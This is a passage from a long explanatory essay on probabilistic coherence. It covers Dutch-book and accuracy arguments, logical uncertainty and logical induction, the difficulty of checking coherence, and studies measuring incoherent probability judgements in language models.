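Incoherence can also cost money when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose a maintenance system assigns a probability of 0.04 to a machine part failing this year and 0.93 to it surviving, and the company replaces any part whose chance of failure is above 0.05. The company's decision then depends on how an engineer words the question. If the engineer asks about failure, the system gives 0.04 and the company keeps the part, but if the engineer asks about survival, the system gives 0.93, which implies a 0.07 chance of failure, and the company replaces it.

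Suppose the rule is based on a cost of $5,000 for a replacement and $100,000 for a failure. If the true chance of failure is 4%, replacing the part costs $1,000 more on average than keeping it. If the chance is 7%, keeping the part costs $2,000 more on average than replacing it. In both cases the company makes the worse choice under one of the two wordings, but no bettor profits from its loss.

The nearest coherent credences are 0.055 and 0.945. With these, the company would replace the part however the engineer worded the question. But if the true chance is 4%, it would now make the wrong choice every time.

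The conflict matters only because the company's threshold lies between 0.04 and 0.07. With a threshold of 0.10, the company would keep the part under either wording. Konek uses this idea to build a measure of how well credences guide action. Every choice between two bets on an event has a threshold like the company's. For each choice, Konek calculates how much worse the option selected using a credence is than the best available option, then averages over the decisions the agent might face. Under fairly weak assumptions, this average is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the dominance theorem also applies to decisions. For any incoherent credences, some coherent set does better on average across these decisions, whatever the facts are.

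This claim is weaker than a Dutch book because it is about an average, so the coherent set may still do worse in a particular decision. Levinstein argues in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* that the appropriate scoring rule depends on the decisions an agent expects to face. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The logarithmic score gives a threshold of 0.05 about five times the weight of one at 0.5, so it would better suit the maintenance company, whose decisions depend on small probabilities.

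### Would such losses make advanced AI coherent?

Some researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, use avoidable losses to predict how advanced systems will behave. They argue that a sufficiently capable system will not follow a strategy that is worse than another by its own standards, and that any system that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow such strategies. They conclude that capable systems will look like expected-utility maximizers, which includes acting on coherent credences. Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2007.

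The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the middle step. Results such as Savage's start from axioms about preferences and don't mention avoidable losses. Money-pump arguments do describe such losses, in which a series of trades leaves an agent with something it likes less than what it could have kept, but they work only if the agent accepts the trades. An agent could avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Thornley's main target is the axiom that an agent must be able to rank any two options, which concerns preferences. For credences there is a theorem about sure losses, so the part of the argument that concerns beliefs is better supported.

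The election system can still use the same kind of policy, as Schick objected, and refuse whichever bet would complete a package with a guaranteed loss. A defender of the alignment argument can reasonably reply that the bettor could add a very cheap ticket that pays the system $1 if some one-in-a-million event occurs. The package would no longer lose in every outcome, so the system could accept it under its policy, but it would still lose about 10 cents almost every time. To refuse this package and accept good ones, the system has to weigh each package's possible gains and losses by their probabilities, and if it does this consistently, it is acting on a coherent distribution.

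That is a reason to expect coherent actions from a capable system that trades on its own account, but a much weaker reason to expect coherent answers from a language model. The trading program could use a single distribution internally while the model still gave users 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7.

Losses from incoherence also change a model only if they affect its training. If a company replaces a sound machine part because the model's answer depended on how an engineer phrased a question, the company bears the loss, and the developer may never hear about it. Even training directly on forecasting accuracy may reward coherence only weakly, because removing an incoherence can improve the score far less than knowing more about the events.

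Models may become more coherent even without pressure from exploitation. Andrews cites Hagendorff and colleagues (2023), who found that later generations of language models departed less from rational choice than earlier ones. Better general reasoning would explain that trend at least as well as that pressure would.

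## Can a reasoner with limited computation be coherent at all?

The laws of probability apply to mathematics as well as to elections and the weather. When philosophers state these laws for sentences, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, one axiom gives every logical truth a probability of 1. A coherent reasoner must therefore be certain of every logical truth, including those nobody has proved, a requirement called logical omniscience.

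Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who hasn't computed it might sensibly have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7. But the axioms of arithmetic determine the digit. If it is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If it is not a 7, the credence must be zero. So 0.1 is incoherent either way. Giving 0.1 to each of the ten digits doesn't help, even though the credences add up to 1, because only one of the ten outcomes is possible. The only coherent assignment gives 1 to the correct digit and 0 to the others, so requiring the reasoner to be coherent amounts to requiring it to know the digit.

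*Embedded Agency* (2019) defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Unlike uncertainty about a coin toss, a reasoner can resolve it just by thinking, though this takes time.

### Worlds that the reasoner has not ruled out

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking looked for a standard that real people could meet. The paper discusses a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

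*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) develops Hacking's answer. The conclusions of the Dutch-book and accuracy arguments depend on which worlds count as possible. Hacking counts the "personally possible" worlds, those the agent has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other kind of thought.

Pettigrew gives the example of a logic student who has just learned to use truth tables and has to assess the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, which is true in all four rows of its table. Before filling in the rows, the student has not ruled out worlds where the formula is false, so a credence of 0.8 is acceptable. If the student knows that exactly one of a formula and its negation is true, their credence in the negation must then be 0.2. Completing the table rules out every world where the formula is false, so the student's credence in it must then be 1.

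This standard is too lenient by itself. A reasoner that never thinks rules nothing out, so any credences between 0 and 1 would meet the standard. The system that gave 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.7 to "A or B" would also meet it if the system had never worked out that two candidates can't win the same election.

Pettigrew uses a theorem about the value of information, by the statistician I. J. Good, to decide when logical ignorance deserves criticism. Suppose a ticket costs 8 cents and pays $1 if the digit is a 7. For someone with a credence of 0.1 that it is, buying the ticket has an expected gain of 2 cents. Someone who planned to compute the digit first and buy only if it was a 7 would have an expected gain of 9.2 cents. Computing the digit is therefore worth 7.2 cents, and a person for whom it costs more should remain ignorant. An agent with unlimited computing power and memory can't justify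 ignorance this way, and Pettigrew thinks that ideal agents are still required to be logically omniscient.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the axioms until the reasoner finds a proof doesn't determine what it should believe in the meantime. A credence of 0.9 that the unknown digit is a 7 would satisfy Hacking's standard as well as 0.1 does.

### Why checking coherence is hard

Checking coherence can be impractical even when the questions involve no difficult mathematics. Andrews notes that a computer can find the best Dutch book by solving a linear program in time polynomial in the number of atoms and events. This is practical if someone can list the atoms, as in an election with 100 candidates and one winner, which has only 100. But each of 100 unrelated propositions may be true or false whatever the others are, so together they have 2¹⁰⁰ atoms, or about 10³⁰, which is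 too many for anyone to write down the linear program.

A better method might avoid listing the atoms, but probably not in every case. Dragonevskiy, citing 1988 work by Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, notes that deciding whether given probabilities for a list of logical sentences are coherent is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Nobody knows a fast method for finding solutions, and such a method could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

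If m credences are coherent, some distribution over at most m + 1 atoms yields them, because any point in the coherent set is a weighted average of at most m + 1 of its corners. Given those atoms and their weights, a computer can quickly confirm the match, but finding them is hard. If a system is certain of every sentence on a list, for example, its credences are coherent exactly when some assignment of truth values makes all the sentences true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

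A bettor faces the same difficulty and may be unable to find a Dutch book against an incoherent system, or to confirm that a suspected Dutch book wins whatever the outcome.

However, the result concerns credences that a system already has. Producing coherent credences can be easy. A system that is certain of a single world only has to check whether each sentence is true in it. A more useful system could store a thousand worlds and give each sentence a credence equal to the share of them in which it is true. Its credences in all combinations of the basic propositions would be coherent, though it couldn't distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from zero. If the propositions have to obey complicated rules, finding even one world to store may be as hard as solving the satisfiability problem.

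No program can be fully coherent about arithmetic, however long it runs on each question. Suppose a program gave coherent credences to all arithmetical sentences and was certain of every theorem. Someone could then go through the sentences in order, accepting each one or its negation and keeping the joint probability of everything accepted above zero. This procedure would answer every arithmetical question without contradicting the axioms. The incompleteness theorems of Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser show that no program can do that.

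### Coherence in small groups

A reasoner that can't check all its credences together can still check a few at a time. Dragonevskiy imagines traders who may combine bets on at most k propositions that are linked by a known rule of inference. With k = 2, a trader can compare a claim with its negation, or two wordings of the same claim. With k = 3, it can also compare two claims with their conjunction, or catch the error in the election example.

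Dragonevskiy's "ladder" theorem applies the link between arbitrage profit and distance from coherence to each permitted group separately. A trader restricted to these groups can guarantee at most the largest arbitrage profit available from any one group, per unit of stake. Raising the group size limit k never lowers this profit, and it reaches the full arbitrage profit once a group can include the whole list. For a fixed k, a computer can run all the checks in polynomial time.

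| Propositions | Pairs | Groups of three | Atoms if all are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | about 1.1 billion |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 10³⁰ |

A group of three propositions has at most eight atoms, so checking each group takes little computation if the logical relations among its propositions are already known. But if the propositions are long formulas, deciding whether two of them can both be true may itself be a satisfiability problem.

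Credences can pass every check on pairs and still be incoherent. Suppose a system gives a credence of 0.4 to each of three candidates, of whom at most one can win. Any two of these credences add up to 0.8, which is allowed because it is below 1, but all three add up to 1.2. A bettor who sells the system a $1 ticket on each candidate collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The arbitrage profit is at least $0.20, or about $0.067 per ticket. A bettor limited to pairs of candidates can't guarantee any profit.

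There are similar examples for every k. If k + 1 mutually exclusive events each have a credence of 1/k, any k of the credences add up to 1, but all k + 1 add up to more than 1. In these examples, the undetected arbitrage profit shrinks as k grows, from 0.167 for k = 2 to 0.009 for k = 10.

Small groups also limit how far errors can spread through a long argument. If some premises imply a conclusion, a coherent reasoner's doubt about the conclusion (1 minus its credence) is at most the sum of its doubts about the premises. Dragonevskiy extends this result, due to the philosopher Ernest Adams, to reasoners that break the rule by up to δ at each step. Suppose an argument starts from a claim with a credence of 0.99 and has ten steps, each adding one new premise with a credence of 0.99. If the reasoner obeys the rule exactly, its credence in the final conclusion is at least 0.89. If it is off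 by 0.02 at every step, the guarantee falls to 0.69. After a hundred steps, even a reasoner that makes no errors has no guarantee, which is appropriate because many small doubts about the premises can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

### A market for mathematical claims

Local checks don't explain why 0.1 is a better credence than 0.9 that an unknown digit of π has a particular value. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard that does, called logical induction. It limits a bettor's computing time instead of the number of propositions in a bet, and lets the betting continue forever.

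The reasoner publishes new credences every day, which serve as prices for tickets that pay $1 if a sentence is true. Meanwhile, a "deductive process", such as a theorem-proving program, adds to a list of proved sentences. Each trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy sets how many tickets to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices so far, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

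To value a trader's tickets on day n, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of truth values that agrees with the sentences proved by then and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". These worlds play much the same role as Hacking's personally possible ones. Let Tᵢ be the trades on day i, including the money paid or received, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be their total value in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

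{W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, W is any world still open on day n}

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one ticket a day takes a limited risk until the proof appears. From then on, every ticket it buys is certain to gain 50 cents, so its profits grow without limit and it exploits the market. If the price instead rose to $1 within a week of the proof, the trader would make a few dollars and the market would still meet the criterion. Unlike de Finetti's standard, the criterion permits sure losses as long as they don't grow without limit.

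### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion by simulating the traders. Their algorithm numbers all the efficiently computable traders and admits trader k on day k. It runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, scaling down any trade whose losses could exceed the budget. It then merges all the copies into one large trader, weighting the copy of trader k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ so that the large trader's possible losses stay finite. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so the algorithm only has to prevent the large trader from exploiting it.

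On day n the algorithm looks for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars under any assignment of truth values. To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a function that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. The function is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only tickets that cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it can't gain. The algorithm tries different lists of prices until it finds one that keeps the trader's possible gain within 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to $1, so the large trader never gains more than $1 in total.

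The election example shows how much incoherence this permits at first. Suppose the only trader buys a tenth of a ticket on "A or B" at 70 cents and sells a tenth of a ticket each on A and B at 50 and 30 cents. It makes 1 cent on the trades. The algorithm also considers impossible assignments, such as "A or B" being true while A and B are both false, in which case the trader would gain 11 cents. The limit on this gain is 12.5 cents on day 3 and 6.25 cents on day 4, so the algorithm could accept these incoherent prices through day 3 but not afterwards.

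### What the market learns, and when

Any market that meets the criterion becomes coherent in the limit. Each price converges, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The limiting prices form a probability distribution over all the worlds consistent with the axioms. Suppose the axioms ruled out A and B together, but the prices of A, B and "A or B" settled at 50, 30 and 70 cents. A trader could wait for the proof that A and B can't both be true, then buy "A or B" and sell A and B every day, gaining 10 cents each time.

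An earlier algorithm by Abram Demski was also coherent in the limit, but logical induction has the advantage of learning patterns before proofs are available. Suppose that a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but that the axioms can't prove this in general. For each input, the only proof may be to run the program, which might take longer than any reasoner can wait. It is still easy to write down, for each input, the claim that the output is 0, 1 or 2. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the market's credence in the nth claim on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs take. If late digits of π look random to every efficient trader, the market's credence that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 0.1, which is sensible even though ordinary coherence forbids it.

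The market can also handle sentences like Caie's. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents, the price approaches 50 cents as n grows. This depends on the continuity requirement, because a trader that bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold otherwise would leave no stable price.

None of these results guarantees coherence on a particular day, and the algorithm's credences are in fact incoherent every day, because it gives a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences. Some sentence and its negation therefore both have a price of zero, and anyone who took both tickets would be sure of a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a market meets the criterion. So nobody could show from a finite record of an AI system's answers that the system fails it.

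There is also no general way to calculate how long the market takes to become confident in a provable sentence. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any level below 1, such as 0.99, and name a day after which the market's credence would stay above that level if the sentence were provable. We could then search for a proof while checking whether the credence falls below any level after that level's deadline. If the sentence is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, the credence converges to a value below 1, so it eventually misses a deadline. This procedure would determine whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

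The algorithm is also impractically slow, since it searches blindly through lists of prices and has no way to spend more computation on a question that somebody needs answered. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents the criterion as only a "partial solution". Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use, and they suggested trying much simpler traders in a limited domain, with approximate methods for finding prices.

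### What a bounded reasoner can be held to

Dragonevskiy's later work adapts the idea of a limited bettor from logical induction for testing and training. Limiting the size of each bet gives a definite measure of incoherence for a finite list of answers. Logical induction limits computing time instead, and no finite list can violate its criterion. But Dragonevskiy's measure doesn't reward learning patterns in advance. A system that gave every unknown digit of π a 0.9 chance of being a 7, and a 0.1 chance of not being one, would pass a check on each claim and its negation.

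The most reasonable norm for a bounded system combines this measure with Hacking's standard. The system's answers should contain no incoherence that a check of a stated size would find, given the logical relations that the system accepts or its developer has supplied. When someone proves a new relation, the system should correct any credences that conflict with it. The right size for the checks depends on how much computation they take and how much is at stake in the decisions, as with the 8-cent ticket.

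Limited computation therefore excuses only some kinds of incoherence. It excuses a credence of 0.1 in an unknown digit of π, and it may excuse an inconsistency that appears only when someone compares a hundred answers at once. But if a system accepts that A and B can't both win, it has no such excuse for giving A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3, and "A or B wins" 0.7, because a single addition is enough to find the mistake.

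## How incoherent are present AI systems?

Language models make coherence errors that one could catch with a single addition. They make these errors more or less often depending on the model, the questions, and how the researcher obtains the credences.

### Reading a credence from a model

The same model can look more or less coherent depending on whether a researcher asks it for a number, reads the probability of a word such as "yes", or counts repeated answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of them correct. For each label, they asked whether it was correct and, in a separate request, whether it was not. The two credences should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.122 on average when the model stated its probabilities, and by 0.293 when Li and colleagues used the probability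 of the first word of its answer. With the second method, the model in effect answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs.

Li and colleagues put the same questions to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its credences departed from coherence by 0.064. Some of that could be random variation between answers, so they asked every question twice and found that the violations were about five times as large as the variation could explain. Jev assigned too much probability to "yes", and its credences in the three labels summed to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

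Counting repeated answers has a different weakness. The shares of the different answers always sum to 1, so no model can fail a test of whether they do. When Matta and colleagues instead asked a model how confident it was in each of its own answers to a factual question, the total differed from 1 by about 5 on average. For example, a model that gives six different answers over several attempts and is nearly certain of each has a total of nearly 6.

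### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) ask whether norms of rationality apply to language models at all. They take a belief to be a state that is defective if it is false. They argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because its internal states do their job whenever they help predict the text, whether or not they are true. But developers usually train a model further on human ratings, and if the ratings reward truthful answers, some internal states may become beliefs in this sense. Coherence norms would then apply to the chatbot but not to the text predictor it was built from. The argument is weaker if raters mostly reward answers that sound right.

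A model's incoherent answers may accurately reflect what it believes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which tests whether models act on the beliefs they report, points out that a decision maker can actually hold beliefs that violate the laws of probability.

### An early finding and what has changed

Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They asked separately for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of each without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

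P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

All four models were incoherent in a way that psychologists had already found in people. Sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms came out close to zero, while sums with extra positive terms came out too high.

One explanation is that each judgement is pulled towards 0.5. In a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler, a person imagines N cases, counts those in which the event happens, and combines the count with a prior centred on 0.5. If θ is the underlying probability and β is the strength of the prior, the average judgement is

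N/(N + 2β) · θ + β/(N + 2β).

Suppose a model's underlying probabilities for the election are a coherent 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". With N = 8 and β = 1, it reports 0.5, 0.34 and 0.74. The first two add up to 0.1 more than the third. Zhu and Griffiths prefer this explanation but concede that a rival theory, in which random noise distorts the judgements, fits their data about as well.

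In both model families, the larger version was less incoherent. The strongest models have since become much better at the simplest checks. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's credences in an event and its negation summed to 1 almost perfectly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation, but that their credences from separate conversations often fail to sum to 1, are higher for a narrower event than for a broader one, or change when the same event is described differently.

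### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar ran the most thorough test of answers from separate conversations. They picked 50 trading days in late 2025 and two stocks for each, which gave 100 "stock-days". They gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, usually without the stock's name, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range. There were four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. In the basic test, they asked each question in a fresh session. Across all their experiments, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

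The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 per unit of stake for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. To become coherent, a model would have to change at least one credence by the amount of this profit, but none by more. On an average stock-day, that change was 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was the most coherent of the fifteen models, ahead of newer flagships such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

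Even GPT-OSS-120B was noticeably incoherent at times. A bettor could have guaranteed a profit of at least 0.1% of the stake on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and at least 1% on six of them. Random variation explains little of this, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs of the test. Averaging the five runs therefore lowered the profit only modestly.

The models differed far less in accuracy. Their average Brier scores lay between 0.197 and 0.216. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. Presumably this is partly because nobody can predict the next day's return very well, so even a much better forecaster gains little. The two rankings nevertheless agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. (Some of the newer models may have seen these returns in training, which could have improved their Brier scores.)

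### Coherence as a sign of accuracy

In an earlier study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues found a similar link on ordinary forecasting questions. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles and generated logically related ones. They then applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One check compares a question with its negation, another compares two paraphrases, and several involve conditional probabilities.

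To put all ten on one scale, they also used a bettor's guaranteed profit, but against a market maker whose payments depend on the logarithms of the prices. For credences p in a claim and q in its negation, the profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The logarithmic measure is zero when p + q = 1, and it gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, as do credences of 0.89 and 0.01. Andrews and Sarkar's arbitrage profit is 0.05 in both cases. The logarithmic measure is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The larger penalty seems right if an event with a credence of 0.01 might really have a chance of 0.11. Paleka and colleagues count any value of 0.01 or more as a failure. A second measure allows for noise by comparing the credences with those of an imaginary forecaster that simulates the world many times and reports how often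 each event happens.

More consistent forecasters had better Brier scores. The correlation across forecasters was above 0.9 for some checks, such as whether P(A) times P(B given A) equals P(A and B), but other checks predicted accuracy poorly. Because these correlations are across different models, they do not show that making a given model coherent would make it more accurate. A more capable model may be both more coherent and better informed.

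### Linked events and irrelevant remarks

Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks together, such as the probability that both would fall sharply. Adding these questions raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the basic test. A longer list can only raise the profit, so they also compared lists of equal length, each with four events about one stock and four joint events. Only in the "linked" lists did the four joint events add up to one of the single-stock events, which gave the model one more sum to get right. The profit was higher for linked lists, by 0.001 for two stocks and by 0.002 for two days of the same stock.

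Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect and could raise the profit tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar added the same note from the person requesting the forecast to every question in a set. Most of the seven notes they tested made the answers significantly less coherent, including ones saying that the person had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Coherence fell most when the person expressed optimism, or admitted they didn't know but had a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%".

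A remark repeated in every question can make a model's credences inconsistent simply by pulling them all towards the same number. Suppose a model has credences of 0.3 in an event and 0.7 in its negation, and the remark moves each a tenth of the way towards 0.7. The first becomes 0.34 and the second stays at 0.7, so they sum to 1.04 instead of 1.

Giving the model useful information did not reliably help either. It became more coherent when told how often past returns had fallen in each range, but considerably less coherent when instructed to count those returns itself and then apply judgement. Adding a news headline about the company also made it considerably less coherent.

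Asking all 14 questions in one request almost eliminated the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced it, but pairing less closely related events increased it. So the model can answer this list coherently when it sees the whole list, but mostly fails to reconstruct the other answers when it sees one question alone. The test covered only one model and a short list of simple events, and answers that are coherent within one batch may still disagree with those in the next.

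### Reasoning through an unknown

Many practical questions depend on something the reasoner has to work out first. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gives the example of several newspapers reporting on whether a textile factory will close. One of them, the Gazette, is either careful or careless, and the model sees some evidence about which. By the law of total probability, the chance of closure must equal

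P(careful) · P(closes if careful) + P(careless) · P(closes if careless).

The correct values satisfy 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked seven recent models for each of these probabilities in a separate call, and compared each model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. Other items concerned machine faults or claims with several components. The gap between the direct and implied answers is in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a move from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as one from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

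To tell whether a gap came from unstable answers or from judgements that consistently conflict, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. If the gap is 0.3 under one wording and −0.3 under the next, the answers are unstable, and averaging them would reduce the gap. If it is 0.3 under every wording, the model's judgements conflict regardless of how the question is asked. Averaging over three wordings still leaves a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracts that to estimate the persistent part.

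| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent part | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

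(The persistent part is a root mean square over a subset of the items, so a few large errors can push it above the average gap, as with DeepSeek.)

The two best models came within 2 percentage points of coherence on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but more of Gemini's seems to be persistent contradiction. These estimates are rough because they rest on 83 cases, and the intervals for Gemini and GLM overlap. For Grok, Opus and GLM, the persistent part could be zero. Where it exists, its direction mostly varies from item to item, so a developer could not remove it by adding a fixed correction.

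All seven models did well when the prompt stated every probability and the question was a calculation. They did worse when the prompt used words like "usually", and worst when it combined verbal evidence with a claim made of several parts, where the gap reached 0.80 for Haiku.

Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned least, but they differ from the others in many ways, so Potash also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. The wording that drew more reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less coherent. These comparisons don't settle whether some reasoning is better than none. Matta and colleagues found that telling a small LLaMA-3 model to think step by step reduced its inconsistency on two-step questions by 41% but hardly changed its sensitivity to wording.

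Potash compared the models' answers with the correct probabilities and found that incoherent answers tended to be wrong in every model. When the direct answer and the one built from parts differed by more than 0.5, the direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when they differed by 0.1 or less. Some of this is unavoidable, because two answers that disagree cannot both be right, but a large gap is still a useful warning to someone who doesn't know the correct answer. Which of the two answers to trust depends on the model. When they disagreed badly, the one built from parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

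### Models that look coherent because they are certain

Like the dogmatist described earlier, a model that is certain of everything can trivially pass many coherence tests. For example, probabilities of 1 along a chain multiply correctly because 1 × 1 = 1.

In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou propose CoherenceBench, a set of tests that measure coherence, stability under rewording, and usefulness, which includes whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. One test uses two-step questions, such as who directed the film that won a certain prize. Supplying the first answer (the film) makes the question easier, so the model's confidence should not fall. In a closely related paper by the same team, a Qwen model's stated confidence broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, mainly because it was nearly always close to 100%. When the researchers instead measured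 confidence by the agreement among sixteen sampled answers, the rate was 31%. Some of those violations are probably due to chance, since estimating a true agreement rate of 80% from sixteen samples gives a standard error of 10 points.

Dragonevskiy ran into the same problem before the training experiments described earlier. He planned to drop the project if the median arbitrage profit against four small models was below 0.05, because there would be too little incoherence to train away. The median was 0.024 for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.000 with 3 billion and 0.0001 with 7 billion, and 0.019 for SmolLM3, which has 3 billion. All four were below the cutoff, so the models appeared nearly coherent on this measure.

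The two larger Qwen models were almost completely certain of nearly every answer, including answers about invented people and objects. The smallest Qwen model was less certain, so its low score is better evidence of coherence than theirs. SmolLM3 was confident about real facts and unsure about invented ones, as it should be. This suggests that the false certainty comes from how Qwen was trained and not from size alone.

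The models also gave inconsistent answers across formats. Dragonevskiy posed the same propositions as yes/no questions in Russian and as true/false questions in English. Betting one format against the other earned an average of 0.15 per unit staked from the smallest Qwen model, 0.02 from the middle one and 0.06 from the largest. The largest was perfectly consistent about capital cities, but on comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths the median profit from checks on negation and rephrasing was 0.43 and 0.48. The maximum for a pair of bets is 0.5, so the model was typically almost certain of both sides of these questions.

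Comparing formats also exposed a fault in the measurement. In the first run, the Cyrillic letter labelling one option was also the first letter of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers. Dragonevskiy's filter for unusable responses missed the problem, and the run had to be discarded.

### Changing credences without new evidence

A coherent agent that conditionalizes expects its future credence to equal, on average, its current one. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. In the election example, the system has a credence of 0.5 in A and expects early news that will either raise it to 0.625, with probability 0.8, or lower it to zero. The average is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to test whether a model's starting credence predicts how the credence will change. If high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall, the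 model is entrenching its first opinion instead of responding to evidence.

Another way to test the property is to give a model its own output as input, since that output contains no new information about the world. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes experiments by Falck and colleagues in which GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B generated data, then predicted again with those data added to the prompt. The predictions drifted consistently, particularly over longer sequences.

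In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary multiple-choice questions. The model answered each question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view, and they recorded the probability it gave to each option. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the drift.

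Some of this may come from the unusual request to keep answering. On one set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly but only 50% of the time under the repeated-answer procedure without the five starting answers. A settled average is also necessary but not sufficient for coherence, because a model's credences could still move predictably after particular sequences of answers if the movements cancelled out.

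Updating on real evidence seems to improve less with scale than other kinds of coherence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models broke other laws of probability less often but were no more consistent with Bayes' theorem when they judged abstract propositions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models from several families, released in different years and answering without a reasoning step, failed to update accurately even in a simple setting where a formula gives the exact answer.

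## How can coherence be built into a system's structure?

The most direct way to build coherence into a system is to store one probability distribution and calculate every answer from it.

### One distribution behind every answer

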